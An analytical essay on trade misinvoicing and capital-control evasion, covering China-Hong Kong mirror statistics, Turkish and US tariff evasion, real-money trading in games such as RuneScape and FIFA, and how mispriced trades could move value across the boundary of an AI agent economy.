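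China's recorded imports from Hong Kong rose from about $1bn a month to about $3bn, and in May 2016 they were 242.6 percent higher than a year earlier. The mismatch between the two sides' records is stronger evidence of misinvoicing than the rise itself, because a real boom in trade would have appeared in both. Lelyveld reports in *China's False Trade Data May Play Policy Role* that, for March 2016, China recorded an increase of more than 116 percent in imports from Hong Kong, while Hong Kong recorded an 11 percent fall in exports to China.

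The Council on Foreign Relations put the inflated imports at about $25bn a year, an eighth of the rate at which money came in during early 2013. According to a Reuters report in Asian Legal Business, the gap between the two import figures was a record $1.9bn in December 2015 and $1.4bn in March 2016.

Deutsche Bank compared the $2.2tn that Chinese banks recorded as payments for imports in 2015 with the $1.7tn of goods that customs recorded, and concluded that over-reported imports were probably the most important illegal channel for moving money out of China. According to Finance Magnates' *Phantom Goods Mask Billions in China Illicit Outflows*, Deutsche Bank attributed $328bn of the money that left between August 2015 and January 2016 to misreported trade. That is about $55bn a month, almost 30 times the record gap with Hong Kong.

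The two measures partly complement each other. A firm that pays for goods that never existed may file nothing with customs, so the payment would show up in Deutsche Bank's method but not in mirror statistics. But an importer that pays an old bill, or pays early for goods due next year, also makes a payment with no matching import. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, studied the outflows at the time and thought much of the money was probably repaying foreign debt. Firms with dollar debts had good reason to repay them quickly because the renminbi was falling. The $500bn difference therefore includes both fraud and legitimate payments, in unknown proportions.

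Lelyveld also asked why the authorities had let the Hong Kong trade go on. Derek Scissors, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, suggested to him that they were using the false imports to gauge capital flight and could tolerate losing some $20bn a year. This is doubtful, because China had launched a national campaign against false invoices and smuggling in February 2016, and the head of one logistics company told Reuters that surprise inspections at Hong Kong's border posts had doubled. The campaign may have failed to stop the trade because it pursued small cases. Investigators in Yunnan province had 459 cases involving goods worth about 30m yuan altogether, or roughly $10,000 each.

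Scissors seems right that the money would have left China another way. China's recorded spending on foreign travel jumped from $128bn in 2013 to $236bn in 2014, although the number of tourists rose by at most 20 percent, and it reached $292bn in 2015. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that officials have revised these figures heavily. Even so, the increase was several times larger than anything in the Hong Kong import records, and travel spending needed no customs declaration.

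### Two prices for the renminbi

In December 2015, China recorded $22.3bn more in exports to Hong Kong than Hong Kong recorded in imports from China, the largest gap since March 2013. This looks out of place because over-invoiced exports bring money into a country, and capital was leaving China at the time.

Liu, Sheng and Wang (2020), in *Faking Trade for Capital Control Evasion*, explain how firms can profit by overstating both imports and exports. Since late 2010 the renminbi has had two legal exchange rates with the dollar, one on the mainland, which the central bank manages closely, and one in Hong Kong, where traders set the price more freely. Capital controls prevent ordinary buying and selling from closing the gap. Suppose a dollar costs 6.8 yuan on the mainland and 6.9 in Hong Kong. A firm takes 6.8m yuan to a mainland bank, buys $1m and sends it to its Hong Kong affiliate as payment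 for overstated imports. The affiliate sells the dollars for 6.9m yuan and returns the yuan as payment for overstated exports. The firm gains 100,000 yuan, or about 1.5 percent, before costs. If it could do this every month for a year at the same rates and reinvested the gains, it would earn about 19 percent.

Imports and exports are both overstated in this case, but the net capital flow is close to zero because the money that left the country as dollars came back as yuan. The export gap alone is therefore not evidence of a net inflow.

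When the renminbi is worth more in Hong Kong than on the mainland, firms can run the same circuit in reverse, which also inflates both imports and exports. The study therefore predicts that false trade should grow with the difference between the two exchange rates, regardless of where the renminbi is worth more. It was mostly worth more in Hong Kong from 2011 to early 2014, and mostly worth more on the mainland after mid-2014. In the monthly data for both periods, the gaps in import and export records widened as the exchange-rate difference grew. When the difference rose by one standard deviation, the gaps rose by about a third of a standard deviation.

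This evidence is unusually persuasive for a study of national totals. Duties and tax rates seldom change from month to month, so they can't explain the movement. A steady trend in trade or record-keeping would not have followed the difference in one direction before 2014 and in the other afterwards.

The three economists also divided products by whether their values in 2015 followed Benford's law, the expected pattern of first digits. Electrical equipment, jewellery, optical instruments and works of art failed the test, while farm products, textiles, wood and vehicles passed. The gaps moved with the exchange rates for the products that failed, but showed no significant relationship for the rest. This check is weaker than it looks, because electrical goods and jewellery are also light and valuable, and firms might choose them because they are cheap to transport rather than because customs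 can't verify their prices. Either reason would make sense for someone moving money.

For December 2015, when the two rates differed by 1 percent, they estimate that the difference caused about $7.2bn of false trade. That was 15 percent of all recorded trade between the mainland and Hong Kong, but only 27 percent of the total gap, even though this is the best-documented case of its kind. Other schemes must account for some of the remaining $19bn or so. *Interest Arbitrage under Capital Controls*, for instance, finds that Chinese firms reported fictitious deals in goods bought for immediate resale abroad, which gave them a reason to move money both in and out. Some of the remainder may be the ordinary mismatch between the two sets of records.

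### Controls across countries

China's controls and its neighbour are both unusual, so the link between controls and gaps may not hold elsewhere. Patnaik and colleagues compared the trade records of developing and industrialised countries with those of their industrialised partners from 1980 to 2005, and tested which conditions went with larger gaps.

Countries with more open capital accounts had less export under-invoicing, as one would expect if exporters hide dollars mainly because the law forbids them to keep any. Openness made no significant difference to import over-invoicing. A duty one percentage point higher was associated with about 0.3 points less over-invoicing, and an overvalued currency was associated with slightly more.

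Bhagwati expected this contrast. Patnaik and colleagues also attribute the lack of an effect on imports to duty evasion, which offsets capital flight in the records. Buehn and Eichler's finding that misinvoicing responds to the parallel premium is consistent with this.

Comparisons between countries are much weaker evidence than the Chinese episodes. Governments tend to open their capital accounts when their economies are stable and their institutions are improving, and better institutions also keep better trade records. Patnaik and colleagues warn about this problem. They also point out that gaps shrank in rich countries as those countries dropped their controls, but their regressions find no significant effect of openness among rich countries alone. In the United States, apparent under-invoicing fell from more than 14 percent of exports in about 1980 to under 1 percent in 2005, but the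 country had already abolished its main capital controls in 1974. Something else, perhaps better export statistics, must explain most of that decline.

### A Turkish tax and a Philippine inspection

Subsidies can change invoices too, but Turkey's export incentives of the early 1980s are hard to use as a test. They encouraged real exports as well as the fictitious ones that Celâsun and Rodrik found, so the growth in recorded exports does not by itself show how much of the increase was real.

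A later Turkish policy allows a cleaner test. On 13 October 2011, the government raised a tax on imports bought on credit from 3 to 6 percent of their value. Importers that paid in advance owed nothing. Demir and Javorcik (2017), in *Forensics, Elasticities and Benford's Law*, used confidential customs records to calculate the share of each product from each country that Turkish firms bought on credit. They measured these shares over a year that ended more than twelve months before the increase, so that importers could not have been preparing for it.

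They then compared Turkey's import records with its partners' export records. Under-reporting grew by about 6 percent more for goods that firms had bought entirely on credit than for goods they had never bought on credit. This was a tripling, since under-reporting had averaged only about 3 percent in 2011. Importers seem to have understated prices rather than quantities. When they repeated the test on imports for processing, which are exempt from the tax, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

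The first digits of declared values changed too. Before the increase, both taxed and untaxed imports followed Benford's law, but afterwards only the untaxed ones did. Demir and Javorcik calculate that importers would have had to invent about 40 percent of the values in a typical group to cause the shift they estimate for goods bought fully on credit. That seems like a lot to avoid a 6 percent tax, especially when the penalty was three times the unpaid amount. But the digits and the mirror records come from different sources and changed at the same time, and it is hard to think of an innocent explanation for both.

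At the old rate of 3 percent, they could not detect significant evasion. They think the tax was probably too low to justify the cost and risk of cheating. If so, this is evidence against Buehn and Eichler's view that deterrents affect only the amount of fraud.

Importers could also avoid the higher charge by paying in advance instead of buying on credit. The average share of imports bought on credit fell from about 20 to 14 percent after the increase. Many firms presumably did start paying in advance, which was legal, but some may only have told customs that they had. Comparing values would not reveal these false claims.

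The economist Dean Yang documented that Philippine importers avoided inspection by using export processing zones. Judging a policy by one channel can therefore mislead, since a smaller gap on the inspected routes alone would have looked like success. The rise in Chinese travel spending suggests a similar shift.

### America's missing imports

In 2025 China reported exporting $112bn more to the United States than American customs recorded, according to a Bloomberg story in The Spokesman-Review, *China’s $112 billion cargo gap shows record U.S. tariff evasion*. The gap was the largest ever, at about a quarter of China's reported exports to the country. American duties were at their highest in a century. Michael Kersey, whose company sells lawnmowers made in China, had paid duties as high as 45 percent.

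Ten years earlier, Day had found that the North American countries recorded more imports from China than China recorded exports to them, even after she counted goods that passed through Hong Kong. She wasn't sure why. The gap between American and Chinese records has since reversed, which permanent differences in the two countries' methods can't explain. If the causes of the old gap persist, the amount missing from American records is greater than $112bn.

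The Spokesman-Review describes how importers evade the duty. In a "delivered duty paid" sale, the foreign seller handles shipping, the customs declaration and the duty, and the American buyer pays a single price. Such sales are legal, but they let a seller understate the value without the buyer knowing. Ram Radhakrishnan, who runs a freight company, has lost customers to firms that offer to deliver $1,000 of goods for $1,200 when the duty alone should be another $1,000. That leaves $200 for freight and duty, so at a duty of 100 percent the seller must have declared the goods at $200 or less, and at less than $200 if the freight cost anything, unless it used a false product code. Other sellers advertise shipping for as little as $0.70 a kilogram with taxes included. Since customs charges duty on value, not weight, an honest firm would need to know what was in the box before quoting such a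 price.

The seller also needs someone to sign the declaration. The United States, almost alone among rich countries, lets foreign companies with no real presence there act as the official importer. A supplier can set up a company overnight, post a modest bond and close the company before investigators arrive at an address that may be false. Carrie Owens, a former customs enforcement official, says such firms look like any other domestic business. Customs tends to pursue established American importers instead, because it can find them.

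High duties give honest firms a reason to change their declarations as well. Under the "first sale" rule, an importer may declare the price at which goods first left the factory. If a Chinese factory sells a mower to a trading company for $70, and the trading company sells it to an American importer for $100, China records $100 and the importer may lawfully declare $70. The importer saves more when the duty is higher. A gap between the two countries' records that grows with the duty is therefore strong evidence that traders are responding to the duty, but some of the response may be legal.

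Other explanations are that China's figures are wrong or that the trade is attributed to the wrong country. China refunds tax to exporters, so an exporter can claim a bigger refund by overstating its sales, which widens the gap even if the American declaration is accurate. Transshipment, or sending goods through a third country, can also widen it. If China records goods sent through Vietnam as exports to the United States, but the American importer declares them to be Vietnamese, they will be missing from America's recorded imports from China, and its recorded imports from Vietnam will be too high by the same amount. This may well be fraud, but it misstates the origin of the goods, and their declared value can still be correct.

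Small parcels are a weaker explanation for the record gap. Until May 2025, parcels from China worth up to $800 could enter the United States duty-free and with little paperwork. If China counted these goods as exports and American statisticians missed them, they would add to the gap even if nobody had lied. But the end of the exemption should have reduced this part of the gap during 2025.

Federal Reserve research on the gap during Donald Trump's first term attributed nearly two-thirds of it to tariff evasion, and some of the rest to China's tax refunds. The same share of the 2025 gap would be a little under $75bn. The 2025 share could be higher because duties are higher, or lower if many more importers have learned to use the first-sale rule.

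The government set up a task force on trade fraud in August 2025 and promised rewards to informers. At the same time, according to an unnamed official, the Department of Homeland Security moved staff from trade investigations to immigration enforcement. Customs warned in January 2026 that a complaint about a competitor might take several years to resolve. A bill that would make foreign importers hold enough assets in the United States to cover the duty they might owe had not advanced.

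In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that many of Trump's tariffs were illegal, though he tried to keep the barriers in place. Kersey may recover some of the duty he paid, but he expects to keep losing sales to competitors who evade whatever duties remain. The ruling also offers a new way to test what makes up the $112bn gap. If American importers were undervaluing goods to avoid the tariffs, the gap should narrow for products whose duties fall and persist for those whose duties stay high. If Chinese exporters were inflating their sales to collect tax refunds, the ruling gives them no reason to stop.

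## Online games: mispriced trades in economies with complete records

Customs investigators rarely get both declarations for a shipment, and they almost never see how the two firms settled the difference. The operator of an online game has a log of every trade inside the game, but it can't see payments players make to each other through a bank. Games therefore show how much complete trade records help when the settlement is hidden.

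In a massively multiplayer online role-playing game (MMORPG), thousands of players share a fantasy world. They earn game money, usually called gold, by fighting monsters or gathering materials, and use it to buy goods from one another. Most operators forbid real-money trading, the sale of gold for real money, but professionals do it anyway. Lee, Woo and colleagues (2018) describe the typical business in *No Silk Road for Online Gamers!*. "Gold farmers" collect gold on many accounts, often using automated programs called bots, and pass it to a "banker", who sells it to customers. Websites advertise the gold and provide a payment service that protects both buyer and seller.

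### A fortune for a worthless rock

Suppose a player pays $5 on one of these websites for 1m gold. The player's character then meets the seller's character in the game and sells it a worthless rock for 1m gold. The operator's log shows the absurd price but not the $5. *Challenges of Securing Massively Multiplayer Online Games* (2023) explains that the security team therefore has to look for accounts with a history of suspicious trades.

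This works much like the $1.2m invoice for the $1.0m machine. A permitted purchase moves the value, and the two parties settle the rest of the bargain where the authority can't see it. It isn't strictly misinvoicing, though, because the log correctly records what the seller's character paid for the rock.

An absurd price is easier to interpret in a game than at a border. Players have no customs duties to avoid by understating a price, and the operator usually knows what an item sells for. The main innocent explanation is generosity, as when an experienced player gives a friend an expensive sword.

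One blogger proposed ending real-money trading by banning all trades in which one player gives far more than the other. The game designer Raph Koster replied in *Does trading suck?* that an operator would have to abolish all trade and even stop players from healing one another. Players can charge dollars for any favour, as Koster says, but gold sellers have to deliver gold, and the operator of RuneScape tried to make that impossible.

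### RuneScape's limit on unbalanced trades

Jagex, the British company that runs RuneScape, had several reasons to act by late 2007. Bots were crowding out ordinary players, and many gold sellers used stolen credit cards. Jagex's *Wilderness and Real-World Trading Q&A*, published about a year later, said that card fines and departing players might have bankrupted the company. The fan-run RuneScape Wiki claims that banks had also threatened to cut off its payment services, but this is uncertain.

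Jagex's *Trade and Drop Changes* announced that the total market value of the items a player gave had to be within 3,000 coins of the value received, and that no player could gain or lose more than 3,000 coins through trade in any 15 minutes. A player could swap an item worth 15,000 coins for one worth 17,000, but not a bucket for a party hat, one of the game's most valuable items. Jagex applied these limits at once to certain accounts, most of them new. Other players at first saw only a warning, which gave them time to return borrowed items and hand out Christmas presents.

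When the full ban took effect in January 2008, Jagex's *Unbalanced Trade Removal* raised the limit for paying members who had completed more of the game's quests, up to 30,000 coins. The lower of the two players' limits applied to each trade. On the Grand Exchange, the game's central market, players could trade at up to 5 percent above or below the market price. The lead designer, writing as Mod Mark, later announced limits of 5,000 to 60,000 coins in *Trade margin increase*, which a fan wiki dates to 30 September 2008.

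The limits made delivery slow. The table shows how long a seller would need to deliver 1m coins to one customer by trading around the clock:

| Limit per 15 minutes | Trades needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 coins | 334 | About 3½ days |
| 30,000 coins | 34 | About 8 hours |
| 60,000 coins | 17 | 4 hours |

A seller couldn't speed up delivery by using more accounts, because the rule also limited how much the customer could gain. It also didn't help to split a delivery into many small trades, as an importer might split a false amount over several invoices, because Jagex added up each player's gains and losses.

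Jagex also closed other routes. A seller could have dropped gold for the customer to pick up, lost a bet on a duel or let the customer kill the seller's character and take its belongings. The company limited the stakes in duels, hid valuable dropped items from other players and ended most fights in which the winner kept the loser's property. Jagex expected gold sellers to look for ways round the rule, as Philippine importers had looked for ways round inspections.

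### Fewer gold sales and fewer presents

About a year later, Jagex said that real-money trading was "MASSIVELY reduced", and that botting and card fraud were also at some of the lowest levels it had seen. It gave no figures and was defending an unpopular decision, so what happened after it lifted the limit is better evidence.

The change also hurt ordinary players. They could no longer give friends large presents or move wealth between their own accounts, and many missed fighting for one another's possessions in an area called the Wilderness. In *A Word About Our Updates*, Jagex conceded that the rule would be tough on law-abiding players and would bring the company neither money nor members. It added substitutes, including a way to help other players with their skills and a system for sharing what a group won from monsters.

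The rule also depended on accurate reference prices. Suppose the official value of a rare sword is 10m coins, but buyers will pay 12m. Under the rule, the owner can't accept 12m for the sword alone. But the owner can add items that nobody wants and that have an official value of 2m, so that both sides of the trade appear to be worth 12m. Players called this junk trading. Jagex welcomed it, saying that it let people make the trades they wanted without allowing real-money trading.

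The second part of that claim is doubtful. If junk with an official value of 1m coins is really worth 100,000, a gold seller can buy it from a customer for 1m and so transfer a net 900,000 coins in a trade that looks balanced. Demand for junk may have pushed its real price towards the official one, as Jagex suggested, which would have narrowed this loophole. But an operator with a complete record of trades could still have the wrong price for an item, partly because its rules kept players from trading at the real price.

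### Lifting the limit

Jagex had begun allowing larger trades between long-term friends, but players kept asking for more. In December 2010 it launched a petition on restoring free trade and the Wilderness, followed by a referendum. More than 1.2 million people voted, and Mark Gerhard, Jagex's chief executive, reported in *RuneScape Referendum* that 91 percent were in favour. The lead designer, Mark Ogilvie, told Massively (2011) that Jagex could now identify bots and shut down gold-selling websites much faster. It could also confiscate gold instead of banning the player, which he said led to fewer repeat offences.

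Free trade returned on 1 February 2011, and the official price became only a guide. Later that year, Jagex's *Update on our ongoing battle against bots* called botting an "inevitable" result of the decision and admitted that "the war is not going in our favour". The company had little reason to exaggerate the failure. Illicit trade apparently fell when the limit came in, and bots were a huge problem again after Jagex removed it. This is fairly good evidence that the limit worked. However, the bots may also have improved, and Jagex never published sales figures for either period.

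The vote showed that players disliked the limit, but the limit may still have worked. Ogilvie had said that he didn't want to withdraw free trade again, and Jagex chose a narrower restriction. In *Anti-Gold-Farming Measures*, Gerhard announced that new free accounts could give away no more than 25,000 coins every 24 hours, counting both gifts and unbalanced trades. A copy of the notice on a fan site suggests that it dates from November 2011.

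This was much stricter than the original limit of 288,000 coins a day, but it applied only to the accounts that gold farmers could create for free and throw away. Established players were unaffected, and new ones could still receive gifts of any size. Buying a membership removed the limit permanently. A farmer could still deliver 1m coins in a day by using 40 new accounts, since the rule no longer limited what the customer could gain.

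### Price bands in FIFA

In FIFA Ultimate Team, a mode of Electronic Arts' football game, people collect cards representing footballers and trade them for coins on the Transfer Market. A customer who has bought coins outside the game can list a nearly worthless card at a very high price and wait for the coin seller to buy it.

On 9 March 2015, EA Sports announced a minimum and maximum price for every item in *FUT*, based on past market prices. It also ended open bidding, so sellers had to name a price within the range. Unlike the EU's price thresholds for Chinese clothing, these limits blocked trades at prices outside the range.

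A band limits how much each trade can move. If a card is really worth *v* and its maximum price is *P*, an overpriced sale moves at most *P* − *v*. Selling a common card worth 300 coins at its maximum of 5,000 moves 4,700 coins, so delivering 1m takes 213 sales instead of one. Selling a star player's card worth 500,000 at its maximum of 700,000 moves 200,000, so five sales are enough. But the customer must start with 500,000 coins or a card worth that much, so a band obstructs poor customers more than rich ones.

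Unlike RuneScape's rule, a price band does not limit how often people trade. EA had already made repeated transfers harder in February by closing the Transfer Market on its website and mobile app, which coin sellers used to move coins quickly. In *FIFA Ultimate Team and the Transfer Market*, a notice of 25 March, EA Sports said the price ranges had helped restrict illegitimate transfers, but it gave no figures. The February closure and a new daily limit on matches may have accounted for some of the improvement.

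Neither notice reports how sellers responded to the price ranges. Sellers could have made more trades, switched to expensive cards, or asked customers for their passwords and earned the coins directly on the customers' accounts. Price ranges would not stop the last method.

EA also had trouble setting the prices. In just over two weeks it made more than 650 adjustments and introduced separate ranges for Xbox, PlayStation and PC, because the same card had different values on each. It had also wanted the bands to make the best footballers more affordable, which conflicts with the other aim. If the maximum is below what buyers will pay, the card's owner has a reason to ask for the rest outside the game.

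### Finding sales in complete logs

Lee and colleagues tried to identify gold sales without blocking any trades. They used about 6 million transactions from Lineage, a Korean MMORPG, between April 2015 and June 2016. Their method relies on who trades with whom, so it can work even when no price looks unusual.

They chose the server where real-money trading seemed most active and mapped each week's trades as a network, then used an algorithm to divide the characters into communities that traded mostly among themselves. They sorted the communities into five types by shape and examined how the members played. In a large star, for example, many characters send everything to a few central ones, as gold farmers do to a banker. They labelled some types as sellers and others as buyers, and counted trades between the two as gold sales, which made up 5 percent of all trades.

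To check the labels, they looked at how many members of each type the operator had banned for using bots:

| Type of community | Share of trading characters | Label | Banned for bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| One giant community | 10.2% | Buyers | 10.1% |
| Large stars | 37.0% | Sellers | 65.6% |
| Small stars | 33.4% | Sellers | 23.0% |
| Chains | 15.6% | Sellers | 10.6% |
| Tiny groups | 3.8% | Excluded | 7.6% |

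The evidence against the large stars is strong, but the method labels 86 percent of all trading characters as sellers. Although one business may run many characters and this server was an extreme case, the small stars probably include many ordinary players. The evidence against the chains is even weaker, because their ban rate was almost the same as the supposed buyers'.

The characters in the chains made money by buying goods cheaply and reselling them. Lineage penalised any character that used shops more than 40 times a week, so a trader who reached the limit passed everything to another character and took it back a week later. Lee and colleagues inferred that these traders also sold gold for real money. This is plausible, but reselling goods at a profit is not enough evidence for it.

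As a second check, they collected advertised sales from two websites with about 90 percent of the web traffic in the Korean market. The weekly number of suspected sales had a correlation of 0.47 with the number advertised, while other trades showed no significant correlation. The method therefore detects a real signal, but the two series share only about 22 percent of their variation.

Lee and colleagues could not calculate the method's error rates. The websites did not show which game accounts were involved, the advertised amounts were only maximums, and payment and delivery could happen at different times. Without a matching record of payments to check each suspected sale against, the researchers could not tell how many sales the method missed or how many honest players it wrongly flagged.

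Even a low error rate can produce many false accusations. Suppose a game has 1 million trades, of which 50,000 are gold sales, and a detector catches 90 percent of the sales while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the honest trades. It flags 45,000 sales and 9,500 honest trades, so about one accusation in six is false.

Other researchers have looked for more direct signs. Woo, Kwon and colleagues (2011) used a month of trade logs from the game AION to trace "free money", which characters hand over without getting anything in return. *PU-Detector* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses a technique that learns from a few confirmed offenders without assuming that everyone else is honest. Customs services can't make that assumption either. Neither approach supplies the missing record of payments.

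### Bans, bonds and the black-market price

Detection also has to lead to a penalty that hurts the offender. According to Jagex's *Bots and Real-World Trading Update*, the company banned 2,300 players in one week for buying gold, including one who had spent more than 140 days in the game. Sellers had much less to lose. In an earlier case described in Jagex's *Rune Essence adjustment*, they had earned gold on throwaway accounts and didn't care if Jagex banned their customers, because they had already been paid.

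Jagex later created a legal way to bring real money into the game by selling "bonds", which a player can buy and then exchange for game membership or trade to other players. MCV's *Jagex chokes RuneScape gold farmers with Bonds system* reported that the wealth generated by gold farming had fallen by more than 80 percent, although this figure also came from the company.

The black market survived. Hogan-Hennessy, Xenopoulos and Silva (2022), in *Market Interventions in a Large-Scale Virtual Economy*, tracked prices in Old School RuneScape, a separate version of the game, in 2021 and 2022. Illicit sellers charged an average of about $0.50 for 1m gold. The paper gives two figures for the official price implied by the cost of a bond, $4.17 and about $1.45, and does not explain the difference. A dollar therefore bought about eight or three times as much gold on the black market, depending on the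 figure used, a parallel premium of roughly 740 or 190 percent. Part of that premium compensates buyers for the risk of being cheated or banned.

In December 2021 Jagex introduced a 1 percent tax on most Grand Exchange sales, which raised costs for gold farmers who sold their goods there. Hogan-Hennessy and colleagues found no change in the black-market price and inferred that the tax had not meaningfully affected real-money trading. But 1 percent of $0.50 is half a cent, and sellers' prices ranged from $0.45 to $0.58, so the researchers could easily have missed the effect. They also had no data on how much gold was sold.

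## AI agents: mispriced trades at the edge of an agent economy

People can enjoy a game without taking money out of it, so an operator can reasonably try to keep the game's economy closed. AI agents are programs that search, negotiate and pay on behalf of an owner, and most now run on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. Keeping an economy of agents closed makes less sense, because their trades are useful mainly for what they bring to people outside it.

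In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. Its permeability is how much it and the outside economy affect each other. The researchers expect a highly permeable agent economy to emerge without anyone planning it, as agents join ordinary markets. They fear that a crisis among the agents could then spread to the outside economy. Their precedent is the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that researchers mostly blame on automated trading.

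One remedy they consider is a separate currency for agents, which owners could exchange for ordinary money under regulation and perhaps human supervision. For currencies that serve a single community, they discuss an earlier proposal to forbid exchange or set a fairly low limit on it. They don't want to close the boundary completely. Agents have to deal with people and businesses that use ordinary money, so "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless".

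A government with capital controls is in much the same position, since it restricts the movement of money but needs imports. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that goods and services will cross the boundary too, and they worry about scams that trick agents into spending money. But the safeguards they describe for the boundary cover currency exchange and identity verification, and they do not consider that mispriced goods could also move value across it.

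### Data worth 100 credits, sold for 10

The economics of trade misinvoicing suggests that mispriced goods would also move value across the edge of an agent economy. This is an inference from trade between countries, and the example is hypothetical.

Suppose a gateway exchanges one agent credit for one dollar. Anyone can bring dollars in, but each owner may convert at most 50 credits a day back into dollars. An agent inside has data worth 100 credits, and an outside buyer wants it. In an honest sale, the buyer would bring in $100, and the agent's owner could take out only 50 credits that day.

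Instead, the two owners agree that the agent will sell the data for 10 credits. The buyer brings $10 through the gateway and pays. The buyer's owner then sends the remaining $90 of the price from a bank account to the seller's owner, who now has 10 credits inside the agent economy and $90 outside it. Value worth 90 credits has left the agent economy, although nobody has converted any credits into dollars. Ten such sales in a day would move $900, or 18 times the cap.

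This is an under-invoiced export, like copper that a mining firm sells for $1.0m and declares at $0.8m. The same method can also take out credits that the agent already holds. If the agent buys the data from another inside agent for 100 credits and then resells it for 10, its balance falls by 90 credits and its owner gains $90 outside.

A seller of data, unlike a seller of copper, can keep a copy, so the agent economy still has the data but loses the $90 that an honest buyer would have brought in. If the gateway keeps dollars to back the credits, it has $90 less to meet later conversions.

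In the reverse case, the inside agent buys a market report worth 10 credits from an outside service and pays 100. The service wants dollars, so it has to convert the credits. If the cap applied, it could convert only 50 credits that day. But a gateway operator that wanted agents to buy outside services would have reason to exempt such payments, as governments sell dollars to importers. If it does, the gateway pays out $100, and the service keeps $10 and passes $90 to the agent's owner. Again, 90 credits' worth of value has left without counting toward the cap, this time through an over-invoiced import.

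Owners could also use outside payments to gain an advantage inside the agent economy. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same amount of agent currency so that their agents can bid for resources such as computing time on equal terms. Suppose ten users receive 100 credits each, and one pays each of the others $50. In return, their agents each buy 100 credits' worth of computing time and resell it to the payer's agent for 10 credits. The payer's agent gets 900 credits' worth of time for 90 credits. A gateway would have nothing to inspect, because the computing time was already inside.

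The first two schemes are profitable only if the cap prevents owners from converting as much as they want, or if conversion carries a fee or tax. A lower cap insulates better against honest conversion, but it also makes evasion more valuable, just as strict exchange controls raise the parallel premium.

### Partners, payments and prices

Misinvoicing requires a partner, a hidden settlement and a price that is hard to check. Agents' owners could find all three, in some respects more easily than importers can.

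A company could act as its own trading partner by running one agent inside the economy and another outside it, which is easier than secretly owning a foreign supplier. Tomašev and colleagues describe identifiers that anyone can generate from a cryptographic key, without registering, for use by disposable agents. They also propose credentials proving that a unique human is behind an account, but such a credential would not reveal that this person has a business partner outside the economy. Existing platforms have weaker checks. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026), a review of the agent platform Agentverse, lists a "Know Your Agent" check, modelled on banks' identity checks, among the features the platform lacks.

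The agents' owners can settle with each other as easily as a game player can pay $5 for gold, because they are people or companies with bank accounts and the gateway monitors only what their agents do. Better records of agents' trades wouldn't change this. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes chains of transactions in which an agent buys market data from one agent and analysis from another, and stores an audit trail with another service. That trail could prove that the data changed hands for 10 credits, but it would include the $90 only if the owners chose to record it.

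How hard a price is to check depends on what the agents sell. An hour of standard computing time has a market price. But in one scenario that Tomašev and colleagues describe, an agent sells a robot a summary of what other agents know about conditions nearby. Nobody else may ever buy the same summary, so there may be no second price to compare. The summary resembles Bhagwati's made-to-order machinery. According to *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, Agentverse offers payments and a basic marketplace but no price discovery, and it rates agents only by a single star score.

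Agents can also split a transfer into very small pieces. An importer that spreads a false amount over ten invoices has to prepare ten sets of papers, while an agent could easily make 900 sales, each underpriced by a tenth of a credit. But software can add up the pieces just as easily, as Jagex's did for RuneScape players.

The gateway operator has two advantages over a customs service. It can log every trade automatically, in a form nobody can later alter, and it can refuse a trade before it happens. Both make price rules much easier to enforce, but the operator still can't tell from them what a bespoke service is worth or whether the owners have paid each other.

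Like the sale of the worthless rock, the sale at 10 credits isn't strictly misinvoicing if the gateway logs only what the parties exchange inside the agent economy. If its rules require them to declare every payment connected with the trade, leaving out the $90 is a false declaration. Such a rule would not make the payment easier to find, but it would give an operator who found it clear grounds for a penalty.

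### Agents that sell too cheaply

If a mining company invoices copper at a tenth of its market price, a customs officer can be fairly sure the underpricing is deliberate. The officer can be much less sure when the seller is an AI agent, because agents have sold things far too cheaply when nobody was hiding anything.

The clearest examples come from *Project Vend* (2025), an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had a version of the Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, the agent quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking what they cost and sold them at a loss. Customers talked it into discounts, and it gave away a bag of chips and a cube. It also passed up a profitable sale, promising only to keep the request in mind when offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that sell online for $15. Anthropic reports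 that an employee questioned the agent's 25 percent discount for staff, since they were nearly all of its customers. The agent announced that it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, showed the agent what it had paid for each item and required it to research prices before quoting them. Prices rose, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, which cut discounts by about 80 percent and free items by half. But the chief executive tripled refunds and doubled store credits, and it approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. An auditor who checked only prices would have seen the improvement but missed the money leaving as refunds.

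These agents faced customers who were trying to exploit them, but the setting in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) was friendlier. The company gave 69 employees $100 each and had Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for them, without human intervention once trading began. It ran the market four times in parallel and carried out the trades from one run, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the other runs, each employee had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best.

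Haiku, the weaker model, got worse prices than Opus. For the same item, an Opus seller earned $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the average item cost about $20. Some gaps were much larger. With the same seller and buyer, a broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. A laboratory-grown ruby sold for $65 with Opus and $35 with Haiku. Participants rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had made them. Owners who don't notice a bad price are unlikely to report it, so a gateway operator couldn't rely on complaints to tell careless sales from arranged ones.

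Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested whether agents keep to price limits. Nine models, each playing both buyer and seller, bargained over 50 products sampled from a set of 100 real ones that included cars, electronics and homes. The seller knew the wholesale cost and had instructions not to sell below it. The buyer had one of five budgets, ranging from 20% below wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. Some sellers accepted less than wholesale cost, and some buyers exceeded their budgets or offered more than the retail price.

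The choice of seller affected the discount more than the choice of buyer. Changing the buyer moved the average discount by only 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5, the weakest model, was the seller, while changing the seller moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. Another model estimated the wholesale costs, so some of these sales might not have lost money. But the sellers' instructions set those estimates as the lowest acceptable price, and the sellers still went below it. A limit written into an agent's instructions is therefore less reliable than one the gateway enforces in software.

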